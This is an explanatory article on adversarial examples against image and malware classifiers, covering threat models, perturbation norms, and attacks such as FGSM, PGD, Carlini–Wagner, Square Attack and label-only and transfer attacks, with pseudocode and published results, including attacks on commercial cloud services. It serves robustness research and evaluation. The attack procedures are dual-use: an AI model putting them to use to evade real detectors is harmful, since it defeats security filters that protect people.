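# Adversarial examples: how perturbation budgets are chosen and why robustness results depend on the attacks used

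## What is an adversarial example, and what may the attacker do?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output, while the correct answer stays the same. For example, an image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An attacker changes the pixels slightly, and the classifier returns a different label, although a person would still name the same object. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a deep neural network (a model made of many successive layers of simple computations), labelled correctly and changed them until it labelled every one an ostrich. They magnified the changes tenfold to show them in print.

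Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues also worked with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. Their adversarial changes had a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the classifiers got every altered digit wrong. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. The damage depends mainly on which pixel values increase and which decrease, so tests on randomly disturbed images will tend to miss the problem. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the general difficulty with a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure.

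Feeding an adversarial example to a trained model is an evasion attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes evasion from poisoning by the stage at which the attacker acts. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or modifies training data, or tampers with the model's parameters, during training. For example, a spammer commits evasion by rewording a message to get it past a filter, and poisoning by planting misleading messages in the data from which the filter learns. Perturbation budgets and robust accuracy, both defined below, apply to evasion.

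### Origins

Evasion attacks predate deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied spam filters, and it objects to the common practice of dating the field to 2014. These filters were linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word in a message and compare the total with a threshold. A spammer could push the total below the threshold and keep the message readable with a few well-chosen changes, misspelling words typical of spam and adding words typical of legitimate mail.

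In 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues extended the attack to non-linear models in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (reposted in 2017). They attacked detectors of malicious PDF files that counted how often certain keywords occurred in a file's internal structure. Adding an object to a PDF is easy, but removing one can corrupt the file, so the attacker could only raise the counts. Adding five to ten keywords almost always got a malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. In most cases the attack began by adding the same keyword repeatedly, because that keyword had the largest weight. The paper by Szegedy and colleagues, from the same year, extended the subject to deep networks for image recognition.

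The image version of the problem has long had clear terms. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) summarise them as changing each pixel by at most 8/255 (eight steps on the 256-level scale computers use for brightness) and then measuring accuracy on a test set. They call this a "toy" problem but still consider it largely unsolved.

### The threat model

A claim of robustness means little unless researchers specify what the attacker wants, knows and may do. They call these assumptions the threat model. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, the claim is either untestable or trivial to refute, since an unrestricted attacker can simply replace the picture. To refute a claim, an attack must also stay within its threat model. If the designers of a defence claim robustness to changes of L2 norm up to 1.5, an attack that uses some other kind of change may be useful research, but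 it does not refute their claim.

An untargeted attack succeeds when the model returns any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only when the model returns the particular wrong label the attacker chose, so every successful targeted attack also meets the untargeted goal. In malware detection, the error of interest is usually a malicious program that passes as harmless. The older security literature uses "targeted" differently. Biggio and Roli call an attack "targeted" when it aims at particular inputs or users, and "error-specific" when it aims for a particular wrong label.

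An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how the model's output responds to a small change in each pixel. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the labels or confidence scores the model returns. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows the task, and therefore roughly what the training data looked like. For an image classifier, the attacker also knows that the input consists of pixels.

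The attacker can also train a substitute model and attack that instead. In their PDF experiments, Biggio and colleagues gave the attacker 100 files, a fifth the size of the original training set, and the labels the real detector assigned to them. Attacks computed on the substitute succeeded only slightly less often than attacks computed with full knowledge of the detector, so keeping the weights secret gave little protection.

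Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box evaluation based on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that designers should assume the attacker knows how the system works. Robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box attacker allowed the same changes, but the reverse does not hold.

The permitted change needs a limit because an attack's success depends on the original input. An attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog hasn't fooled the model into an error by getting the answer "dog", since that is now correct. Limiting the size of the change is a proxy for requiring that the correct answer stay the same. Rando and colleagues contrast this with attempts to make a language model produce harmful text, where the output is unacceptable whatever the input was and there is no obvious comparable limit. For malware, a size limit may be the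 wrong restriction, because the requirement is that the altered program still does its harm.

### The formula and the norms

Let f be the classifier, x the original input, y its correct label and δ (delta) the list of changes that the attacker adds, one number per pixel. The untargeted attacker looks for a δ such that

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y

The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the change. The number ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest size the threat model allows. The altered image must also be valid, with every pixel between 0 and 1. For a targeted attack, the second condition becomes f(x + δ) = t, where t is the label the attacker wants.

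Szegedy and colleagues instead looked for the smallest δ that produces the desired label. This gives a distance for each image rather than a yes or no at a fixed budget. The distance also determines the result at any fixed budget. For example, if the smallest successful change to an image has size 0.03, the image is vulnerable at every budget of 0.03 or more.

Researchers commonly use four measures of a perturbation's size. In an image of three pixels, the perturbation δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0) brightens the first pixel, darkens the second and leaves the third unchanged.

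| Norm | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | Largest change to any single pixel | max(0.03, 0.04, 0) | 0.04 |
| L2 | Euclidean length of the change | √(0.03² + 0.04² + 0²) | 0.05 |
| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 0.03 + 0.04 + 0 | 0.07 |
| L0 | Number of pixels changed | two pixels differ | 2 |

(L0 is not a norm in the strict mathematical sense, because doubling every change leaves it the same, but the field calls it one.)

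Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.04 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.04, an L2 norm of 1.12 and an L1 norm of about 31. A budget (epsilon) of 0.045 therefore allows this change under L-infinity but not under L2, so epsilon can only be interpreted if the norm is stated. The gap between the norms grows with the number of pixels changed.

The norms also allow different kinds of change. An L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, an L0 budget lets him change a few pixels by any amount, and an L1 budget limits the total change across all pixels. In a demonstration on MNIST, Biggio and colleagues allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels, where 255 levels separate black from white. That is enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white, or to shift every pixel by about six levels. Which norm suits a task depends on the input. Carlini and colleagues, for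 example, suggest L0 for data whose features are either present or absent.

### Adversarial training

The best-known defence puts the attacker's problem inside the training procedure. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights, written θ (theta), to make a loss L small on average over the training data; the loss is a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

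min over θ of the average over (x, y) of { max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) }

The maximum inside the braces represents the attack, which looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most while the weights are held fixed. The minimum outside represents training, which looks for weights that keep this worst loss small. In practice, the training program computes an adversarial version of each training input against the current weights, updates the weights on the altered inputs with their correct labels, and repeats. If the worst loss were small enough on every input, no permitted change could cause an error. But the program can only approximate the inner maximum by running some attack, so the finished model doesn't have this guarantee, and testing it requires attacking it again and counting the errors.

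### Robust accuracy, and why an attack yields only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the evaluator runs the chosen attacks within the budget. Attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which an attack reaches its goal. The two need not add up to 100%. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack then changes the answer on 400 of those 900. Robust accuracy is 500 out of 1,000, or 50%. If the evaluator attempted only the images that the model originally classified correctly, which is common but not universal, the success rate is 400 out of 900, or 44%.

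Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained networks under L-infinity budgets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 46% against the strongest attacks they ran and more than 64% against weaker black-box attacks. On MNIST, accuracy was more than 89% against the strongest attacks and more than 95% against the black-box ones. Reporting only the black-box figures would have made the networks look considerably more robust.

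True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that no change within the budget can make it misclassify. A successful attack proves that such a change exists for an image. When an attack fails, the evaluator counts the image as correct, although the attack may have missed a change that works. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, provided that the attack stayed within the budget. If the evaluator adds another attack and counts an image as misclassified when any attack succeeds, the measured figure can only stay the same or drop.

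Testing every allowed perturbation would show whether any attack succeeds, but ordinary images have too many to test. Even if the attacker could only raise each pixel of an MNIST digit by epsilon, lower it by epsilon or leave it alone, there would be 3 to the power of 784 combinations, a number with 375 digits. Carlini and colleagues write that evaluators can usually define worst-case robustness exactly but have to approximate it. They call robustness a negative goal because it is the claim that no attack works, which a list of failed attacks does not establish.

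In 2013, Biggio and colleagues tested attacks on classifiers that detect malicious PDF files. When the attack followed the gradient alone, neural networks appeared much more robust than support vector machines. The networks' gradient was close to zero over large regions, so for most malicious files the search stopped after a few steps. They then added a term that steered the search towards files resembling legitimate ones. With the same limit on added keywords, the attack got past the networks markedly more often.

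## How is an adversarial input constructed?

### A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs

The simplest model to attack is a linear classifier, because basic arithmetic gives the effect of any change to its input. Suppose the input is 3,072 numbers, the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). Like the early spam filters, the classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and compares the total, called the score, with a threshold. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each number by up to 8/255, about 0.031.

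An attacker who wants a higher score raises the numbers that have positive weights and lowers those that have negative weights. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If he chooses each direction by tossing a coin, the pushes mostly cancel. The shift is zero on average, with a standard deviation of

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

Both changes alter every number by the same amount, so they have the same size under any norm, but the aligned change moves the score about 55 times as far as a typical random one. If a photograph's score is 0.5 on the correct side of the threshold, the aligned change moves it almost twice as far as the attacker needs. A random change would cross the threshold only if its effect on the score were 29 standard deviations from the average.

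This is the argument that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With n inputs and weights of average size m, an aligned change of ε per input shifts the score by ε × m × n. The L-infinity budget stays at ε however many inputs there are, while the number of small pushes grows with n. (A classifier for larger images may have smaller weights, so the shift itself need not grow in proportion. The advantage over random noise still does grow: with weights of equal size it is √n.)

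The linear argument shows that even a linear model can have adversarial examples, although researchers at the time suspected that they came from the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed the argument on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% when they changed each pixel by 0.25 in the aligned direction.

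### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but it has something that serves the same purpose near a given image. The gradient of the loss tells the attacker, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Goodfellow and colleagues treated these numbers as if they were the weights of a linear model. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is

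x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

where ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attacker runs the network once on the image and computes the loss for the correct label. A second computation, which runs backwards through the layers, gives the gradient for all pixels at once. He then adds ε to each pixel whose gradient is positive, subtracts ε where it is negative, and cuts off any value below 0 or above 1. For a targeted attack, he computes the loss for the label he wants and moves the opposite way, so that this loss falls.

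With ε = 0.03, a gradient of (0.2, −0.001, 0.05) gives the change (0.03, −0.03, 0.03). The method uses only the sign of each gradient component because an L-infinity budget lets every pixel change by the full ε, whatever happens to the others, so there is no reason to change a pixel with little influence by less. Under an L2 budget, a large change to one pixel leaves less for the others, so the best linear step is proportional to the gradient.

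On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM raised a deep network's error rate to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained the same kind of network partly on FGSM examples, its error rate on such examples was 17.9%. Training with random noise of ±ε instead left the error rate on FGSM examples at 86.2%. This fits the arithmetic above, since random changes barely move the score and training on them therefore helps little.

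It is less clear how far the linear account explains deep networks. Many of them are piecewise linear, meaning that their inputs fall into many regions and the network is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether an image and its FGSM version lie in the same region, as a strict reading of the linear account requires. They did not, and the line between them crossed more regions than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

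That conclusion holds for the strict reading, but a network's output can still be nearly linear along a path that crosses many regions. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 test images to an adversarial version made with their own attack, and tracked the network's raw score for the target label. The score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. A linear approximation can therefore be good enough to find an adversarial input even where the network is not linear.

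The argument also doesn't explain why training gives networks gradients that an attacker can exploit so easily. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) offer one rival account. As Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) summarise it in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, networks learn features that help to predict the label but that people cannot see and small changes can disturb. The two accounts are partly compatible, since the first concerns how small changes add up and the second concerns the features those changes affect.

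### Projected gradient descent

FGSM uses the gradient at the original image for the whole distance to the edge of the budget. The gradient changes along the way, however. Mądry and colleagues found that successful perturbations agreed less and less with the original gradient as they grew, and some even pointed against it. Kurakin and colleagues had already replaced the single step with several smaller ones, computing a new gradient after each. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same, usually from a random starting point. For an L-infinity budget it runs as follows:

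```
repeat for each restart:
    z = x + random change between −ε and +ε in every pixel
    clip every pixel of z to the range 0 to 1
    repeat for each step:
        g = gradient of the loss L(θ, z, y) with respect to z
        z = z + α · sign(g)
        clip every pixel of z to the range x − ε to x + ε
        clip every pixel of z to the range 0 to 1
        if the model's label for z is not y: stop and return z
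report that the attack failed
```

The step size is α. After a step, z may lie outside the budget, and the projection moves it back to the nearest permitted point. For an L-infinity budget, this means clipping each pixel separately, first to the range the budget allows and then to the valid pixel range from 0 to 1. For example, a budget of 0.03 allows a pixel with an original value of 0.98 to range from 0.95 to 1.01. If a step of 0.01 lowers the pixel from 0.955 to 0.945, the first clip returns it to 0.95. If the step raises it from 0.995 to 1.005, it is still within the budget but brighter than white, so the second clip returns it to 1. For an L2 budget, the projection instead scales down the whole change until its length is ε.

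The random start matters because a search that follows the gradient uphill can get stuck on a local peak of the loss. Each restart begins at a different point, and the attack succeeds if any run does. The number and size of the steps also matter because they limit how far each pixel can move. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel can cross from one edge of the budget to the other in eight steps. Ten steps of 0.1/255 would move it by at most 1/255, and the attack could fail just because of that.

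Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart, but the loss at these peaks was very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better peaks, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that there might be isolated, higher peaks that gradient methods rarely reach. Their evidence came from their own networks under an L-infinity budget. An attack described below did much better than PGD on one of their MNIST networks under an L2 budget.

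### Searching for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, so an evaluator who wants the result at another ε has to run them again. One run of a minimum-change attack, like that of Szegedy and colleagues, gives results for every budget. Suppose the attack finds changes of size 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09 for four images that the model originally classified correctly. Robust accuracy is then 75% at a budget of 0.015, 50% at 0.03 and 25% at 0.06.

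Like measured robust accuracy, these distances are only upper bounds. Croce and Hein (2019) report in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that attacks in use at the time sometimes greatly overestimated the smallest distance. Exact methods exist for some networks, but they require too much computation for large ones.

#### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner began with the problem as Szegedy and colleagues had posed it. For a target label t,

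minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t and every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

Gradient methods cannot handle the condition on the label directly. The label stays the same over a whole region and then switches, so it gives no hint of which small change brings the switch closer. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced it with a quantity that varies smoothly. Before a classifier reports probabilities, it computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and the label with the highest logit wins. With Zᵢ for the logit of label i, their margin loss is

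M(x′) = max( [largest Zᵢ(x′) among all i ≠ t] − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

If κ (kappa) is 0, the logits are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for ship, and the attacker wants "dog", the loss is 5 − 3 = 2. The loss falls as the dog logit approaches the cat logit and reaches 0 when the two are equal. It then stays at 0, so raising the dog logit further does not reduce it. With a positive κ, the attack continues until the dog logit exceeds the cat logit by κ, which gives a more confident error.

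The condition on the label has now become M(x + δ) ≤ 0. The next step is to move it into the quantity that the attack minimises:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · M(x + δ)

The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to producing the wrong label relative to keeping the change small. If c is too small, the search ends at an image that the model still classifies correctly, while a c that is too large leads to a bigger change than necessary. In a test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded but made larger changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works, trying 20 values in their main comparison and running up to 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each.

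The requirement that pixels stay between 0 and 1 remains. PGD clips after every step, which can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel of the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1). The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel is valid whatever value w takes, and the attack can search freely over w. The complete L2 attack is

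minimise over w: ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖² + c · M(½(tanh(w) + 1))

The choice of loss made a large difference. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on 1,000 images with randomly chosen target labels. The margin loss on logits succeeded every time, with an average L2 change of 3.47. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, also succeeded every time but needed an average change of 4.35. The same margin computed on probabilities succeeded on only 44% of images. When a network is confident, small changes to the image barely alter its probabilities near the original but alter them sharply close to the boundary, so a weight c large enough to start the search is far too large near its end.

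An image file stores pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and some of the resulting changes were so small that rounding could undo the attack. Carlini and Wagner therefore rounded every result and, if the classifier no longer made the error, adjusted single pixels until it did. They could change only the lowest-order bit of each pixel and still make one classifier fail on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their attack also defeated defensive distillation, a defence then regarded as promising.

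The L0 norm counts changed pixels, so it has no useful gradient. The L0 attack therefore runs the L2 attack repeatedly. After each run, it restores the pixel that contributed least to the error and bars the L2 attack from changing that pixel again. It stops when the L2 attack fails using only the remaining pixels.

#### Boundary-seeking attacks

Other minimum-change attacks use the geometry of the decision boundary, the surface where the model switches from one label to another. For a linear classifier, the distance to this surface has an exact formula. In the example with 3,072 inputs, the score is 0.5 from the threshold and the absolute values of the weights add up to 30.72, so the L-infinity distance is 0.5/30.72, or about 0.016 (roughly 4/255). DeepFool, an earlier attack, treats a deep network as linear around the current image, steps to the estimated boundary, and repeats until the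 label changes. It is fast, but it has no mechanism to keep the result close to the original image.

Croce and Hein's attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), adds one. At the current point z it estimates the distance to the boundary with every other label l as

|Z_l(z) − Z_y(z)| / ‖∇Z_l(z) − ∇Z_y(z)‖

and picks the nearest. (The norm in the denominator depends on the one used for the budget: L1 for an L-infinity budget, L2 for an L2 budget.) FAB then takes these steps:

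1. It finds the point on the estimated boundary nearest to z, and the point nearest to the original image x, counting only valid images.
2. It moves to a weighted average of the two points, and slightly beyond it, to make sure of crossing the real boundary.
3. If the model now gives a wrong label, FAB records the image if it is the closest so far. It then moves a tenth of the way back towards x and continues from there.
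4. After the last iteration, it makes three attempts to shorten the best change by searching along the straight line back to x.

FAB thus moves along the boundary towards the point nearest the original. It has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't affect it, because the constant cancels between the numerator and denominator above. The same scaling does affect PGD with cross-entropy. If a designer multiplies every logit by 1,000, the labels stay the same, but the probability of the correct label rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to step in.

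### Attacks without gradients

#### Scores only

An attacker who can see a model's score for each label, but not its weights, can try changes to the input and keep those that help. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does this by random search. For an L-infinity budget of ε, it starts by adding or subtracting ε in vertical stripes one pixel wide, choosing the sign at random for each stripe and colour. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position and sets the change inside it to +ε or −ε, again at random for each colour. It queries the model once per square and keeps the square only if the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label has shrunk. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule, and the attack stops when the predicted label changes.

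Every pixel is therefore changed by the maximum its budget allows almost all the time. Squares work well against image classifiers because many of these apply small square filters to the picture, and a uniform square can fill a whole filter. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of scattered pixels instead, the average number of queries on one ImageNet model rose from 73 to 339. On another, the initial stripes alone fooled the model for at least half of the images on which the attack succeeded.

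Those models had no special protection. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially, allowing 50 runs per image and 20,000 queries per run. With L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, the attack reduced accuracy to 88.25%, close to the best white-box result of 88.13%.

Square Attack also works under gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. On MNIST networks trained by the same method, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested attacks with an L2 budget of 2.5. Accuracy was 69.2% after one run of PGD and 36.0% after 100 restarts, but only 2.4% after a single run of Square Attack.

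#### Labels only

Many systems report only their final decision, so an attacker usually learns nothing from a small change to an ordinary image, because the label stays the same. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, instead starts from an image of random noise that the model already labels differently from the original. It takes a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original, and then a small step towards it. If the label is still wrong, the attack keeps the new image. If not, it tries another direction. It adjusts the length of the sideways steps so that about half of them leave the label wrong. The image gradually comes to look like the original, but the model still misclassifies it.

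On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, the Boundary Attack typically found smaller changes than the Carlini–Wagner attack, even though it used only the network's predicted labels. Brendel and colleagues also ran it against two commercial services from Clarifai, one that recognised brands and one that recognised celebrities. It succeeded against both, but most of the changes had to be far larger than on the ImageNet models.

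The Boundary Attack throws away every attempt that fails. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures as well. Their attack first finds a point almost exactly on the boundary by binary search between the original and a misclassified image. It then queries many points close by, in random directions u₁ to u_B, and computes

(1/B) × (φ₁u₁ + φ₂u₂ + … + φ_B u_B)

where φ is +1 if the model's label is wrong at that point and −1 if it is right. Directions that lead to errors count positively and the rest negatively, so their average approximates the direction of the gradient. The method works only near the boundary, since anywhere else all the nearby labels agree. The attack steps in the estimated direction, returns to the boundary by binary search and repeats. On CIFAR-10 it needed 1,000 queries to get past the model with changes of at most 8/255 on about 70% of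 images. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries for the same result.

With the same number of queries, targeted attacks, which must produce a specific wrong label, make larger changes to the input. After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, HopSkipJumpAttack's median L2 change was 0.84 when any wrong label was enough and 10.95 when the attack had to produce a randomly chosen one. Researchers have continued to reduce the number of queries that label-only attacks need. *ADBA* (2024), for example, reports that its attack outperformed four earlier ones on six ImageNet models.

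#### Transfer from a substitute model

The remaining option is to train a substitute model on the target's answers and attack the substitute, hoping that the altered inputs also fool the target, as Biggio and colleagues did with PDF detectors. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used 800 queries to attack classification systems hosted by Amazon and Google. Amazon's system misclassified 96.19% of the altered inputs, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) trained substitute networks with 2,000 label queries.

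Goodfellow and colleagues explain transfer with the linear account. A change only has to be large enough and point broadly in the same direction as a model's gradient, so one change can work on several models if training has given them similar weights. On MNIST digits that both a deep network and a simple linear classifier got wrong, the two chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that linearity doesn't explain all of these shared mistakes. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* adds some support, reporting that substitutes whose gradients agreed less often in sign with the target's also produced examples that transferred less well.

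If a transfer attack fails, the target may be robust, or the substitute may have been too different from it. Carlini and Wagner suggest raising κ, because an example that fools the substitute by a wide margin is more likely to fool the target.

### What the attacks cost

A forward pass runs the model once on one input, and a backward pass computes one gradient. A black-box attacker must make one query for each forward pass. The figures for the Carlini–Wagner attack and the Boundary Attack are Brendel and colleagues' averages over 20 images on ResNet-50.

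| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it looks for | Cost for one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Gradients | An error within the budget | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| PGD | Gradients | An error within the budget | About 1 forward and 1 backward pass per step, for each restart |
| Carlini–Wagner | Gradients | The smallest change | 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes |
| FAB | Gradients | The smallest change | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass per iteration |
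| Square Attack | Scores | An error within the budget | 31 to 197 queries on average, on three unprotected ImageNet models |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | The smallest change | 1.2 million queries |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | Labels | The smallest change | 1,000 to 25,000 queries in its authors' tests |
| Transfer | A substitute, or data and labels to train one | Depends on the attack used on the substitute | 800 to 2,000 queries in total for training, then none |

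The Boundary Attack's figure is for a search that runs until it can make no further progress. The attack needs far fewer queries to find a change that people can hardly see. Differences in query counts still matter in practice. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 1.2 million queries take about 11 hours and 1,000 queries about half a minute. A service can also block a customer who sends thousands of nearly identical pictures. Researchers who test their own model face neither obstacle, so they can run score-only and label-only attacks alongside PGD. AutoAttack, a widely used ensemble of four attacks, includes Square Attack for this purpose.

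## What does a perturbation budget stand for, and where did the standard values come from?

Every robust accuracy figure depends on the chosen ε, and most results on photographs use one of a few values, such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Researchers usually defend these values by arguing that people cannot see changes this small, or that such changes don't alter the correct label. A budget can also represent the largest change an attacker is able to make, and these three criteria lead to different values of ε.

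### Visibility, the correct label and cost

Szegedy and colleagues described their perturbations as imperceptible, and many later definitions keep that requirement. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018), for example, defines an adversarial example as an input that looks the same as a natural one. It notes that human perception is hard to define rigorously and uses the most popular substitute, a limit on the L-infinity norm. If a budget stands for invisibility, the right ε is the largest at which viewers notice no difference, and experiments with viewers can estimate it.

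The correct label can survive larger changes, since a picture of a cat can be visibly altered and still show a cat. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an L-infinity budget is useful only below 0.5, because an attacker who may change each pixel by 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that gives this grey picture a single label is right for at most a tenth of the images. Mądry and colleagues used this argument to dismiss an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which had tested only against FGSM.

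Labels can become ambiguous well below that ceiling. If no pixel differs by more than 2ε between a cat picture and a dog picture, the picture halfway between them is within ε of both and would have to be labeled both cat and dog. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) shows CIFAR-10 images that are within 8/255 of an image from another class. It therefore gives each training image its own ε, small for confusing images and large for those that clearly belong to one class.

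*Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) sets the limit of visibility for CIFAR-10 at 16/255, and the point beyond which a person would no longer recognise the class at 30/255. These are the researchers' own judgements, illustrated with sample images. The visibility limit should never be the higher of the two, because a change that nobody can see cannot alter the correct label.

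A perturbation budget can also reflect the effort and resources an attack requires. Someone who uploads a picture file can change a pixel by 200 levels as easily as by 2, so effort alone would allow any ε up to 1. Such an attacker is more likely to run short of queries. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) therefore limits both the L2 length of the change relative to that of the image and the number of queries, with five query budgets from 100 to 1,000. Researchers can measure the attacker's effort and resources more directly when the attack changes a program or text message.

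### Pixel precision and ink: the values of 2014

An 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, so it discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range. If an attacker changes every pixel by less than that, a camera or an image file would not register the change. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier therefore should not treat the two inputs differently, at least where the classes are well separated. The argument also explains why they chose the L-infinity norm, which, like precision, limits each pixel separately, however many pixels there are. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) traces the use of L-infinity limits on adversarial examples back to this argument.

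Goodfellow and colleagues changed an ImageNet photograph by 0.007 per value and made GoogLeNet, a deep network, give it a different label. They explained 0.007 as the smallest step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts pixels to its own scale. That step is 1/255, or about 0.004, on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 0.008 on a scale from −1 to 1. Strictly, the argument covers only changes smaller than one step, so even this demonstration is at the limit of what it supports. The argument does not support a budget of 8/255, which is eight steps.

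Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, interpreted the precision argument as a guarantee that a change too small to record leaves an image's class unchanged. They asked how to choose a norm and a size so that every image within the limit belongs to the same class. They also inferred a much looser limit, a root-mean-square change of about 0.1 per pixel (roughly 25 of the 255 levels), from the results of Szegedy and colleagues.

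For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 and gave a different reason. MNIST images are nearly binary, with each pixel recording either "ink" or "no ink". An attacker with a budget of 0.25 can raise a blank pixel from 0 to 0.25 and lower an inked one from 1 to 0.75, which still leaves a wide gap between them. Goodfellow and colleagues added that people read such digits without difficulty. Their argument is that the digit keeps its label, even though a change of 0.25, or about 64 grey levels, is visible. The same argument would allow a budget of 0.3 or 0.4, since rounding each pixel to black or white would still recover a binary digit.

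Their CIFAR-10 experiment used 0.1, but on preprocessed images whose values had a standard deviation of about 0.5. The 0.1 is therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the range from black to white, and must be converted before it can be compared with 8/255. They gave no argument for this value like the one for MNIST.

### How 0.3, 8/255, 4/255 and 0.5 became standard

Mądry and colleagues (2017) wrote that they chose the set of permitted changes to capture how similar two images look to people. They cited Goodfellow and colleagues for the L-infinity limit and called better measures of similarity an important subject for future research. They set the limit at 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but their main text gives no reason for either number.

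The standard MNIST budget of 0.3 is near the limit of the training method. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, retrained the MNIST network at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 and found that training failed above 0.3. They considered this understandable, since changes of that size are plainly visible. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) found a similar limit at about 0.35 and proposed setting the network's initial weights differently to train beyond it. This limit may help explain why 0.3 remained the standard value, but because it depends on the initial weights, it is weak evidence of what people see or what attackers do.

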